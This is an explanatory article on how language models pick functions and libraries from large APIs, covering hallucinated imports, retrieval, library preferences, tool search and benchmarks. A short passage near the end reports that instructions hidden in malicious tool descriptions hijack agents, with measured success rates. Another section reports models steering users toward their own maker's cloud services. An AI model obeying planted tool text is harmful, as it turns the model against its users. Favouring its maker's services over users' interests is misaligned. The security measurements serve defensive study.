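# How language models select functions from large API libraries, and what goes wrong when they import or call the wrong ones

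## From a request to a function call

A large language model is a program that continues text. People now often ask it for text that other software will act on, such as a few lines of Python or an instruction that makes a booking service reserve a table. Such text works only if it names functions that exist and gives them inputs they accept. A single library can offer hundreds of functions and a marketplace of web services tens of thousands, and many of them do nearly the same thing. Choosing the right few is a separate problem from reasoning about the task.

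### Functions, libraries and their two names

A function is a named piece of code that does one job when other code calls it. It takes inputs, the arguments, and usually hands back a result. Its signature sums up how to call it: the name, the parameters (the slots that arguments fill), their types, and the type of the result. Here is a signature, with most of the types left out, from Pillow's *Image module*, the reference page of a Python library for editing pictures:

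`resize(size, resample=None, box=None, reducing_gap=None) -> Image`

A caller has to supply `size`, a pair of numbers in the order width, height. The other three parameters have defaults, so a caller can leave them out. The call returns a new image and leaves the original unchanged.

Python programmers keep functions in modules, which in the simplest case are single files. A library is a collection of modules for some purpose. Programmers get a library by installing a package, which the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines as a versioned archive file that a user downloads from the internet. Packages come from public stores called registries. Python's default registry is PyPI, where any developer can publish, and JavaScript has npm. The functions that a library or web service opens to outside programs make up its API (application programming interface), though researchers often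 use "an API" to mean a single callable function.

A library therefore has two names, which can differ. A programmer types the package name to install the library and uses the import name in code. For Pillow, the install command is `pip install pillow`, but the code begins with `from PIL import Image`. PyPI's *Pillow* page lists Pillow, maintained by Jeffrey "Alex" Clark and contributors, as a fork (a separately developed copy) of the Python Imaging Library (PIL), written by Fredrik Lundh and contributors. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that the fork kept the old import name so that people with PIL code could switch with little effort. Pillow is widely downloaded, with about 724 million downloads in 30 days of late 2026, including automated traffic, according to pepy.tech's *pillow* page.

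By convention, a package's name matches its import name, as with NumPy (`pip install numpy`, `import numpy`), but PyPI does not enforce this. Package names must be unique on a registry, while several packages may provide the same import name, and one package may provide two, as `attrs` provides both `attrs` and `attr`. Installers mostly ignore capitals and treat a hyphen like an underscore, whereas Python distinguishes `PIL` from `pil`. Because no rule converts one name into the other, a model must have learned the pair in training or find it in documentation. The Python Packaging User Guide warns against installing a package just because its name matches an import, since it may be the wrong package or even a malicious one.

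### One task in two settings

Suppose a user has a picture, `photo.jpg`, 800 pixels wide and 600 high, and wants it half as wide and just as high.

In the first setting, tool calling, a developer gives the model a list of tools and the model answers with a structured request to use one. Each tool comes with a tool schema, a structured description of its name, purpose and arguments. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a shared standard for connecting models to tools, requires the arguments to follow JSON Schema, a common notation for describing data. A schema for the picture task could look like this:

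```json
{
  "name": "resize_image",
  "description": "Saves a copy of an image at the given size in pixels. Does not preserve proportions.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path":   {"type": "string",  "description": "Image file to read"},
      "width":  {"type": "integer", "description": "New width"},
      "height": {"type": "integer", "description": "New height"}
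    },
    "required": ["path", "width", "height"]
  }
}
```

The model's answer, stripped to its essentials, would be:

```json
{"name": "resize_image",
 "input": {"path": "photo.jpg", "width": 400, "height": 600}}
```

The model requests a function call, and other code runs it. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, when a tool runs on the developer's side, the model's response stops at the tool request, the developer's code performs the operation, and the result goes back to the model as a new message. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its calls and loops until the task is done.

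The developer can supply the schemas in the `tools` field of a request, as Anthropic's *Define tools* describes. A server can also supply them. Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an application requests the list of tools with `tools/list`, receives it in pages if it is long, and can store it for reuse if the server keeps the tools in a fixed order.

In the second setting the model writes a program:

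```python
from PIL import Image

with Image.open("photo.jpg") as im:
    narrow = im.resize((im.width // 2, im.height))
    narrow.save("photo_narrow.jpg")
```

Both answers produce the same picture. The tool call needs the literal number 400, so the model must already have the picture's width, from the user or from an earlier call, whereas the program works out the width when it runs. The tool list also gives the model every permitted name. A model writing code has no such list of Pillow's functions, so it has to supply `PIL`, `Image` and `resize` from its training unless somebody has put the documentation into its context, the text it reads before answering.

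The descriptions matter as much as the names. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Tool use (function calling)* gives "Gets the stock price for a ticker" as an example of a poor tool description. The better version covers what the tool does, when to use it, what data it returns and what its one parameter means. Similarly, without the sentence about proportions in the picture schema above, a model could reasonably infer that the tool shrinks the height too.

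Pillow has several functions similar to the right one. `reduce((2, 1))` also halves the width, but it rounds a width of 801 pixels up to 401, while the program above rounds down to 400. `thumbnail((400, 600))` keeps the proportions, so it produces a 400 by 300 picture; it also changes the picture in place and returns nothing. `crop` can produce a 400 by 600 picture by discarding half the image. The official example for `resize` halves both the width and the height, so a model that copies it exactly gets this task wrong.

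### Seven steps, and a mistake at each

Between the request and the finished picture lie seven steps. A capable model may run several of them together, but each can fail separately.

1. Recognise the need. The model has to turn to a function at all. It may instead describe how to resize a picture by hand, or write its own loop over the pixels. The opposite mistake is to call a tool for a question that needed none.
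2. Find candidates. Functions that could do the job have to come from memory or from a search. A search for "make the photo narrower" might return `crop` and `rotate` and miss `resize`, whose description does not contain the word "narrower".
3. Choose. With `resize` and `thumbnail` both in view, the model takes `thumbnail`.
4. Import. The model writes `import pillow`, the package name, and Python stops with an error. Tool calling has no such step, because the harness already holds the connection to each tool.
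5. Fill in the arguments. `resize(width=400)` fails, since `resize` has no parameter `width`. `resize((600, 400))` runs, with width and height the wrong way round.
6. Run. A correct call can still fail if the file is missing, or if the machine has an older version of the library than the one the model wrote for.
7. Check. Somebody or something has to compare the outcome with the request. If the model skips this, a picture of 400 by 300 goes to the user as a success.

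Some of these mistakes stop the program, while others let it run but give a wrong result. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,951 code completions in seven programming languages around four mistakes that always stop the program: an invented method (a function attached to an object, as `resize` is to a picture), an invented parameter, an undefined variable and a non-existent import. One example is `df.remove_nulls()`, which sounds like a method from the data library pandas but does not exist there. They left out code that runs but does the wrong thing, because running it cannot settle whether it is wrong, and they describe their benchmark as a lower bound on how common such faults are. It would not cover mistaking `thumbnail` for `resize`.

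### How a model arrives at a name

A model writes a name in tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or a fragment. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its fixed vocabulary, given all the text so far. The system selects one, appends it, and repeats the computation. For a name made of tokens t₁ to tₙ after a context c, the probability of the whole is the product

P(name | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

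The model does not check a list of existing functions during this procedure. After `im.` the token `resize` is likely, and if the request is about width, `_width` is a plausible next token. The result, `im.resize_width`, follows Python naming conventions, but Pillow has no such method. A module, function or parameter that a model uses and that does not exist is called a hallucinated API. Models get common names right because those names appeared often in the training text. Rare or recent names appeared less often, so general patterns about which tokens usually follow others can outweigh the little the model learned about the library.

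In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever ranks the documents in a collection by relevance to the request and adds the top few to the context c before the model starts to write. For function calls, the documents are signatures or pages of API documentation, often one per function. If c includes the entry for `resize`, the model can copy the function's name and the order of its arguments. The model stays the same, so a developer can update the documentation without retraining the model. But the retrieved text only shifts the probabilities, so the model may still write something else. If the retriever has returned the entry for `crop` instead, the model may well copy that.

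### Gorilla and ToolLLM

Two papers from 2023 made large collections of APIs a research subject. They tested the earliest versions of GPT-4 and small open models with 7 billion parameters, so their scores don't indicate how a model from late 2026 would perform. Later researchers adopted their set-ups and definitions, which have remained more useful than the scores.

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,645 API calls that load machine-learning models from three public hubs. The researchers chose these calls because many overlap in function; more than 40 of the models classify images. GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each call and was instructed not to name the API. The researchers then trained Gorilla, a version of Meta's LLaMA model, on the paired requests and calls. To mark an answer, they parsed its code into a tree and searched their database for a matching call. They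 counted the answer as a hallucination if it matched no call, and as an error if it matched a real call that was wrong for the request. When neither model was given documentation, GPT-4 hallucinated in 36.6% of its answers on Torch Hub, one of the three hubs, and Gorilla in 7.0%.

The separate counts pay off once retrieval comes in. Patil and colleagues gave each model a single retrieved document, and the results for GPT-3.5 on Torch Hub, in percent of answers, were these:

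| Documentation in the context | Correct | Hallucinated call | Real but wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 18.8 | 32.8 |
| Top result of BM25, a word-matching method | 38.2 | 7.0 | 54.8 |
| Top result of GPT-Index, an OpenAI model used for retrieval | 60.2 | 1.6 | 38.2 |
| Oracle: always the right document | 66.3 | 1.6 | 32.1 |

With BM25, the weak retriever, GPT-3.5 invented far fewer calls but also got fewer answers right, most likely because it followed whatever document it was given. Counting only hallucinations would therefore make BM25 look like an improvement. In the oracle row, where the model received the right document, about a third of the answers on this hub were still wrong, and those errors are the model's own rather than the retriever's. On TensorFlow Hub, only 5% of GPT-3.5's answers were wrong under the same condition, so the model's own error rate depends heavily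 on the collection.

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied web services at a scale ten times larger. They collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer such services, and kept 16,464 after removing the unreliable ones. These belonged to 3,451 tools in 49 categories. To generate requests, they showed ChatGPT a few sampled APIs and asked what a user might want from them. This produced nearly 200,000 training examples cheaply, but every request had an answer somewhere in the collection, which may not be true of requests from real users.

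No model of the time could read 16,464 descriptions at once, so Qin and colleagues trained a retriever on these pairs of request and API. They scored it with NDCG, a measure that reaches 100 when the relevant functions fill the top places of a ranking. The retriever averaged 84.9 over the first five results, compared with 45.4 for a general-purpose OpenAI text-matching model and 17.0 for BM25. Part of this lead came from its training, since neither of the other methods had been trained on requests of this kind. The right functions were harder to find for requests that needed several tools than for requests that needed one.

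They then gave ToolLLaMA, their own trained version of LLaMA, either the top five retrieved APIs or the APIs from which ChatGPT had written the request. ToolLLaMA completed 67.3% of requests with the retrieved APIs and 66.7% with the original ones. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the retriever finding better substitutes for the originals. The gap is too small to support this explanation, particularly as ChatGPT marked the results and agreed with human judges 87.1% of the time. The comparison does support a more modest and more useful conclusion, that a request can have several right answers in a collection with so many near-duplicates, and a benchmark that accepts only one will mark some good choices as mistakes.

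## Which libraries a model picks from memory

If a developer asks only for a backend web server in Python, the Flask, FastAPI and Django frameworks would all work. Without documentation in the context, the model relies on its training, which favours names that often followed similar text in the training data. Code already in the context and the wording of the request can also shift the choice.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to measure directly how a library's frequency in that data affects a model's choices. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, further training on about 3.5 million tokens full of descriptions of one web service, which strengthened the model's preference for that provider. They also found that, among five services able to do the same job, models tended to choose the one whose description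 best matched the wording of the request. However, the prompt listed the services, so the models did not have to recall them. Exposure in training can evidently shift a choice, but the experiment does not measure how much it affects choices made from memory.

### Eight models without a named library

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks that named no library and told them to use at least one external library, meaning one that does not come with Python. The models, released between late 2022 and late 2024, included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-3B. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems with reference solutions. The researchers removed every task whose description mentioned an external library used in its reference solution, which left 525,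 and collected three answers to each from every model.

All eight models made much the same choices. NumPy (for numerical arrays), pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts) led every list by a wide margin, and no model used more than 39 different libraries. That range looks less narrow beside the reference solutions, which use only 34, though Twist and colleagues see it as a lack of diversity.

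The NumPy results are better evidence of a habit. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. Of the tasks for which a model imported NumPy, between 35% and 45% had a reference solution without it, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share, at 152 of 340 tasks. Those 152 tasks are 29% of all 525 tasks. The habit doesn't extend to every popular library. When Sonnet imported scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the reference solution also used it in 80 of 86 tasks.

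In a second test the models wrote the first code for five new projects, such as a web server or a database application, 100 times each. Twist and colleagues then compared the libraries that dominated both tests with rivals that were gaining stars (users' bookmarks) faster on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code:

| Purpose | Usual choice | Faster-growing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, none |
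| Charts | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |
| Web server | Flask, 88% of answers | FastAPI, 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask, 52% of answers | Ray, 16% |

Stars are a crude measure of a library's prospects, as the researchers acknowledge. Age alone can't explain the pattern either. Celery, another library for distributed computing, is six years older than Dask and has more stars, yet it appeared in only 0.4% of answers. Perhaps the phrase "distributed computing project" occurs near Dask more often in the training text. The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its web servers and Flask in 39%, while five of the eight models never used FastAPI.

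The instruction to import an external library might have inflated these results, so Twist and colleagues repeated the 525 tasks on two models with softer wordings. When the prompt made an external library optional or didn't mention one, the models kept the same favourites and used them almost as often. Only an instruction to keep to the standard library, which comes with Python, noticeably reduced external imports, and the remaining imports came from the same familiar set. For these tasks, the wording affected how often the models used an external library much more than which one they chose.

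### Newer models and existing projects

Nobody appears to have rerun this study on the models of late 2026. The closest later work is *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), which tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a program in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself). Ong and Vikati sent it 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", using three Claude models and four newly started projects. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the answers.

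Newer models picked the older, popular libraries less often. In the one JavaScript project where the survey compared database libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma, from 2019, in 79% of its answers and Drizzle, from 2022, in the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle every time. Ong and Vikati attribute such shifts to more recent training data. Sonnet and Opus are different model lines, so it is fairer to compare Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. Drizzle's share rose from 60% to 100% between those two. These percentages are rough, because each is based on at most 15 answers and Claude Code itself extracted the choices from those answers.

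The agent's choices were still concentrated on a few tools, with GitHub Actions making up 94% of those for automated testing and release and Stripe 91% of those for payments. In 12% of cases, the agent wrote its own solution without an outside tool. Rewording a request changed the leading tool in about a quarter of cases, but the type of project mattered more. To put an application online, the agent chose Vercel in every JavaScript web project and mostly Railway in the Python one.

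Most programming happens in projects that already have their libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents had proposed to 1,832 projects on GitHub. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, 948 of them in Python. NumPy appeared in only 125 of the 1,914 Python changes that imported anything external. Twist and Zhang contrast this breadth with the narrow choices in the eight-model study and suggest that project context and greater autonomy widen the range of libraries a model uses. A simpler explanation is that the agents mostly used libraries the projects already had, since only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency (a library that the project must install).

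An experiment on coding conventions, not libraries, suggests that existing code can override a model's default. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four agents, running two Claude and two GPT models, small web projects to extend. Each task allowed two equally correct styles, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. Without an example to follow, the agents used the same style in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the opposite style, they switched to it in 359 of 360. They mostly followed nearby examples, matching three files from the part of the program they were extending in 96% of runs and three from a neighbouring part in only 4%. If imports follow the same pattern, a model adding a file next to several that use Flask will probably use Flask too, even if it would have chosen another library in an empty folder.

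### When the popular choice is a mistake

Code that departs from the reference solution can still be correct. One BigCodeBench task is to average some random integers. NumPy and Python's own `statistics` module both give the right answer. NumPy's only drawback is that it adds a package to install and keep up to date, unless the project already uses it. Twist and colleagues counted imports but did not measure how often the extra ones did harm, so their 45% is at best an upper limit on unnecessary use.

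Choosing a familiar library also has a practical advantage, because the model has seen more examples of it and should make fewer mistakes in the calls that follow. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages, and three coding tools on applications built with popular and niche frameworks. Success rates were significantly higher for mainstream languages and frameworks. Most of this evidence concerns languages, so it supports the point about libraries only indirectly. Gu and colleagues warn that if popular technologies get better help from AI, more people will use them, and the next models will see even more of them in training.

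A model's default choice is harder to defend when it fails to meet a requirement in the request. Twist and colleagues asked for the initial code of a low-latency trading platform, where delays cost money and Python is a poor fit. When asked separately to rank languages for this job, GPT-4o-mini put C++ first and Python fifth, yet it wrote Python in all 100 answers. When the prompt told it to list the best languages before writing code, it used C++ in all 100. The model could evidently identify a better language, but the ordinary coding prompt did not lead it to do so. The models' library recommendations also poorly predicted which libraries they imported.

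Some preferences have no obvious benefit for the user. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 20 kinds of task, such as storing files or sending messages, for which several cloud companies offer comparable services. They measured how often each model chose services from its own maker or a close partner, then subtracted the rate at which three unaffiliated models chose the same services. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the excess was 18.8 percentage points in single answers and 39.2 when it worked as an agent. For GPT-5.4 Mini, with Microsoft's services counted as OpenAI's, it was 7.9 and 18.2. Four of the ten affiliated models showed no significant excess in single answers. This subtraction removes much of the effect of general popularity, but it cannot show what causes the remaining excess. Models also tend to repeat an early choice. After Gemini 2.5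 Flash used Google in the first file of a project, it chose Google about 90% of the time in later files with unrelated jobs.

### Giving every tool its own token

The models above knew whatever their training text happened to contain. A developer can also train a collection of tools into a model on purpose. ToolGen, a method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this for tool calling, and Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSense*, set out its steps before auditing it:

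1. The developer adds one new token per tool to the model's vocabulary. A single token might stand for the function that fetches trending videos from TikTok. The model then needs one step to name a tool, so the long product of probabilities for a name shrinks to a single factor, P(tool token | request).
2. In the memorisation stage, the model trains on pairs of a tool's description and its token.
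3. In the retrieval stage, it trains on pairs of a user's request and the right token.
4. At use, the model receives a request and produces a ranked list of tokens. A trie, which is a tree of all permitted token sequences, blocks every other output.

The trie prevents the model from generating the name of a tool that doesn't exist, but the model can still choose the wrong tool. It doesn't need tool descriptions in its context to choose. On the usual test requests, such models include a correct tool in the list more than 90% of the time.

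Hathidara and colleagues suspected that this score was a poor measure of what the models had learned, because the usual test requests are long, explicit, and written in the same style as the training requests. So they trained models by this recipe on 46,980 tools from the RapidAPI collection behind ToolLLM, and had a language model write 500 shorter requests, some deliberately vague. They counted a request as a success if at least one right tool appeared among the first 50 results, a generous standard. Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, scored 95.7% on the main set of long requests and 43.8% on the short ones. An ordinary OpenAI text-matching model, with no training on these tools, scored 47.0% on the long requests and 55.6% on the short ones.

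Gemma3-4B also answered multiple-choice questions that showed it only a tool's token and asked what "this tool" does, with four options. It got 55.4% right after the memorisation stage but only 31.4% after the retrieval stage, where guessing would give 25%. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell to exactly 50% after the retrieval stage. That stage taught the model to find tools but erased most of what it knew about them.

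Other models kept far more of this knowledge. In the table below, "basic" means ToolGen's recipe with a fixed instruction added to each prompt. "Varied" means that the memorisation stage also trained the model in the reverse direction and on choosing between similar tools. This training used LoRA, which leaves most of the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them.

| Model | Training | Right tool in first 50, short requests (%) | Four-option questions correct (%) |
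|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | Basic | 43.2 | 31.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | Varied | 43.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Basic | 55.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Varied | 49.5 | 74.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | Basic | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | Varied | 48.4 | 76.4 |

Only one small model scored near random, so the general claim that such models are mere lookup tables is too strong. Across 14 trained variants, those with more knowledge of the tools after memorisation tended to retrieve more of them later (a correlation of 0.79). But knowledge and retrieval seem to be partly separate skills, because the varied training increased knowledge in all three models without improving retrieval on short requests in any of them.

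Most of the collapse on short requests came from the style of the training data. When Hathidara and colleagues repeated the retrieval stage with short requests, Gemma3-4B rose from 43.8% to 87.8% on the short test but fell from 95.7% to 86.6% on the long one. Its knowledge score fell further, to 26.0%. A company that can predict how its users will phrase their requests might accept that tradeoff.

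Another weakness is dependence on the trie, which an agent that writes freely may not have. Hathidara and colleagues found that when each tool had a single token, Gemma3-4B kept 75% to 85% of its success rate on short requests without the trie. When each tool's name took two tokens, one for the service and one for the function, the basic version kept only 33%. Any method of this kind also needs further training whenever somebody adds a tool, which retrieval avoids.

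### Steering the choice

For a developer who already knows which library the code should use, the simplest remedy is to name it and say that the instruction takes precedence over the existing code. Zhu and colleagues tested a rule of this kind against code that uniformly used the opposite style. The agents followed the rule and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs, compared with 38 of 60 when they got only a snippet of code as an example. A rule in the instruction file that a coding agent loads at the start worked just as well, and in four open-source projects it raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. These rules concerned style, but agents would probably also follow an equally plain rule about imports.

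An allowed list suits a team that wants to leave the model some choice. Omitting an option from the list seems to affect that choice more than including alternatives does. Catal and colleagues found that showing a model the documented alternatives did not reliably reduce its preference for its own provider, while leaving that provider off the list reduced it substantially. In tool calling, the developer can enforce the list by supplying only the permitted schemas. When a model writes code, it may not follow a list in the prompt. Twist and colleagues told models to keep to the standard library unless external libraries were strictly necessary, and some external imports remained. A team that needs a firm limit therefore also has to check the imports in the finished program, which can stop invented packages too.

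Neither remedy helps with a library that appears rarely or never in the model's training data because it is private, rare or too new. Naming the library gets the import right, but the model still has to guess the functions. The developer has to supply the documentation, as with a familiar library whose current version differs from the one in the training data.

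## Deciding between showing the whole library and searching it

The simplest way to give a model a library's documentation is full exposure, which puts every schema or signature in the context before the model starts, so no search can miss the right one. The obvious objection is that the documentation can be too large for this.

### How much text a library takes

Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, counted the tokens in two collections that researchers use to test agents. AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, has 456 APIs whose schemas take 64,874 tokens, about 142 each. The 257 tools of MCP-Bench, which come from real servers, take 59,278 tokens, about 231 each. At AppWorld's average, the 16,464 APIs that Qin and colleagues collected for ToolLLM would need

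16,464 × 142 ≈ 2.3 million tokens.

At MCP-Bench's average they would need 3.8 million. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, accepts up to 1 million, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

The number of tools is a poor guide to the number of tokens. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, 35 GitHub tools take about 26,000 tokens, while 11 Slack tools take about 21,000, or roughly 1,900 each. Code signatures are much shorter than tool definitions. Pillow's signature for `resize` fits on one line, while the JSON schema for the same job took a dozen, so a developer can show a model far more of a Python library than of a tool catalogue of the same size.

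Even when a whole library fits in the context, the model may not use it reliably. In one of OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-5.4, the model has to retrieve one of eight very similar passages from a long conversation. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% when the conversation was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, 86.0% at 64,000 to 128,000, and 36.6% above half a million. Finding the right function in a large catalogue of near-duplicates is a similar problem, although the test didn't use tool schemas.

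### How tool search works

Tool search keeps most schemas out of the context until the model asks for them. In Anthropic's version, described in Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a request goes through these steps:

1. The developer sends every schema, as before, but marks most of them with `defer_loading: true`. Anthropic's servers hold these deferred schemas and the model doesn't see them.
2. The model starts with the search tool and whatever the developer left unmarked. Anthropic recommends leaving the three to five most-used tools unmarked.
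3. When the model needs something else, it writes a search. In one variant this is a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), and in the other a plain-language query that BM25 ranks by matching words.
4. The service returns up to five matches by default and puts their full definitions into the conversation.
5. The model calls one of them in the ordinary way. The definitions stay in the conversation, so it can use them again without another search.

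Both variants search names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions, so a search for `width` would find the `resize_image` schema from the picture task. A search with no matches returns an empty list rather than an error, and the model then has to try a different search term. Anthropic accepts at most 10,000 deferred tools in a request, which is fewer than ToolLLM's collection contains.

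OpenAI's version, available from GPT-5.4 onwards, shows the model more upfront. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model still sees the name and description of each individually deferred function, so deferring a function mostly omits its parameters. To save more, a developer can group functions into namespaces, ideally with fewer than ten functions each, and the model sees only the group's description until it loads the functions. A developer can also run the search in their own application and return schemas that weren't in the original request, which suits catalogues that vary by customer.

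Researchers had proposed similar systems before these products. One, RAG-MCP (Gan and Sun, 2025), applies retrieval-augmented generation to tool descriptions to shorten the prompt.

### What the vendors measured

Anthropic's typical case is an agent connected to GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk. Their 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything, and Anthropic says tool search typically cuts this by more than 85%. It also reports that tool search raised accuracy with large tool libraries from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

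These are the vendor's internal tests, and Anthropic published neither the tasks nor the number of tools. The gain was also much smaller for the newer model, at 8.6 points compared with 25 for the older one. OpenAI ran an equivalent test on 250 tasks from a public benchmark, MCP Atlas, with 36 servers connected. Putting all the servers behind tool search, instead of every function in the context, reduced total token use by 47% but did not change accuracy. The 47% is lower than Anthropic's 85% partly because it covers all the tokens in a task, while Anthropic counts only the definitions.

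Together, the results suggest that a shorter list does less to help stronger models choose the right function, though the two companies used different tasks. Anthropic now offers tool search on models up to Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, but neither company appears to have published an accuracy comparison for its current models.

### Calling tools from a program

Tool search shortens the definitions, but the results of tool calls take up context too. Suppose a manager asks which of 20 employees overspent their travel budget. With ordinary tool calling the model makes 20 requests for expenses, and each returns 50 to 100 lines that it has to read and add up. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that makes those calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* sets out the procedure:

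1. The developer marks the tools that a program may call.
2. The model writes Python in which each of those tools is a function.
3. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. Whenever it reaches a tool call, it pauses and the developer's application supplies the result.
4. The program carries on with that result, and only its final output goes to the model.

In the travel example, the model would read two or three names instead of 2,000 expense lines. On an internal benchmark with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic found that this approach reduced billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the model makes only one or two calls at a time, scores were also unchanged, but the cost rose by about 8%. A program saves little if the model has to consider each result before deciding what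 to do next.

OpenAI's version uses JavaScript. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls for actions that need a person's approval. A running program can't search for tools, so the model must load any deferred tools before starting it. This matters for large libraries because the model has to know in advance which tools the whole program will need.

A further variant does away with the tool list. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, each tool becomes a small code file in a folder named after its server:

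```
servers/
  google-drive/
    getDocument.ts
  salesforce/
    updateRecord.ts
```

To attach a meeting transcript to a sales record, the model lists the folders, reads the two files it needs, imports their functions and writes a short program. The transcript goes from one service to the other without passing through the model's context. Anthropic says this cuts the token count from 150,000 to 2,000, but it gives these figures for an example and doesn't describe a test. The developer also has to run model-written code, which requires a secure sandbox with limits and monitoring.

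This turns tool calling into the second setting, code that imports a library. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) repeats an argument that this might help because models have trained on millions of lines of real code that calls APIs, but on very few examples of tool-calling formats. That is plausible for well-known libraries, but the files here are new to the model, so it still has to read them before it can use them correctly.

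### What searching costs in accuracy

The best independent comparison, *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested seven MCP gateways, which are programs that connect an agent to many tool servers. Four of them show the agent every tool. The other three make it discover tools. Enkrypt has the agent work through layers, Strata lets it search by meaning, and Bifrost presents the tools as files that the agent uses from code, much as in Anthropic's variant.

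The agents worked on 150 ordinary tasks in travel, finance and customer records. Zheng and colleagues then added up to 1,500 real but unrelated tools. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed. Both models ran in the same harness, OpenAI's Agents SDK.

| Model | Gateways | No added tools | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Show everything | 75.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
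| GPT-5.1 | Discovery | 47.5 | 41.1 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Show everything | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Discovery | 85.1 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 85.6 |

With GPT-5.4, the choice hardly affected success. Discovery scored 2.3 points higher at 1,500 added tools, but each gateway was run only once, and one task is worth 0.7 points. With GPT-5.1, showing everything was better by more than 20 points at every size.

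With no added tools, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.1 lowered scores by an average of 37.6 points for the discovery gateways and 11.9 for the others. Much of the first figure comes from Enkrypt, which dropped 63.4 points because GPT-5.1 failed to follow its layers in order and called tools that didn't exist. Strata dropped 22.7 points and Bifrost 26.7, still about twice the drop under full exposure. The harness was part of the problem, since GPT-5.1 completed 71.8% of tasks with the discovery gateways in a different harness, OpenClaw. GPT-5.1 is an old model by late 2026, so these drops are more relevant to small, cheap models than to the current best ones.

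The results for GPT-5.4 seem to conflict with Anthropic's advice that Claude gets worse at picking tools once it has more than 30 to 50. The kind of tools added may explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues removed every server that overlapped with a task, so an agent had no reason to call the extra tools. Real libraries contain similar tools, and Anthropic gives `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel` as an example of a pair that models confuse. GatewayBench therefore probably understates the harm of a long list. It may also overstate the benefit of search, because in a real library a search for "notification" would return both of those tools and leave the model with the same choice.

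A search can also miss a tool, and a task that needs three tools usually fails if the model finds only two. Showing the whole library removes that risk but is less secure, because a malicious tool can carry instructions in its description and the model always reads every description. With GPT-5.4 and no added tools, attacks hidden in tools or in the data the tools work on succeeded 47.2% of the time when gateways showed every tool and 30.9% when the model searched for them. Almost all of the difference came from attacks hidden in the tools, not the data.

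### What searching costs in time and money

Each search adds a turn in which the model rereads the conversation and writes a query. In GatewayBench, with GPT-5.4 and no added tools, tasks took 20.8 seconds under full exposure and 30.1 with discovery. Discovery became the faster method somewhere between 500 and 1,000 added tools, and with 1,500 added, tasks took 38.7 seconds with discovery and 64.1 under full exposure. Full exposure used 8,300 tokens a turn with no added tools and 233,300 with 1,500, an increase of 150 tokens per added tool, which is close to Zhang's figure for AppWorld. With discovery, tokens per turn rose only from 9,100 to 12,600.

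Prompt caching makes the difference in cost smaller than that difference in tokens. A provider can store its processing of the start of a prompt and, when the next request begins the same way, charge less for that part, often a tenth of the normal price. Tool definitions come early and rarely change, so they cache well. A marker on the last tool caches the whole list, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*. At GPT-5.4's launch prices, the AppWorld schemas cost about 16 cents to send the first time and 1.6 cents on each later turn.

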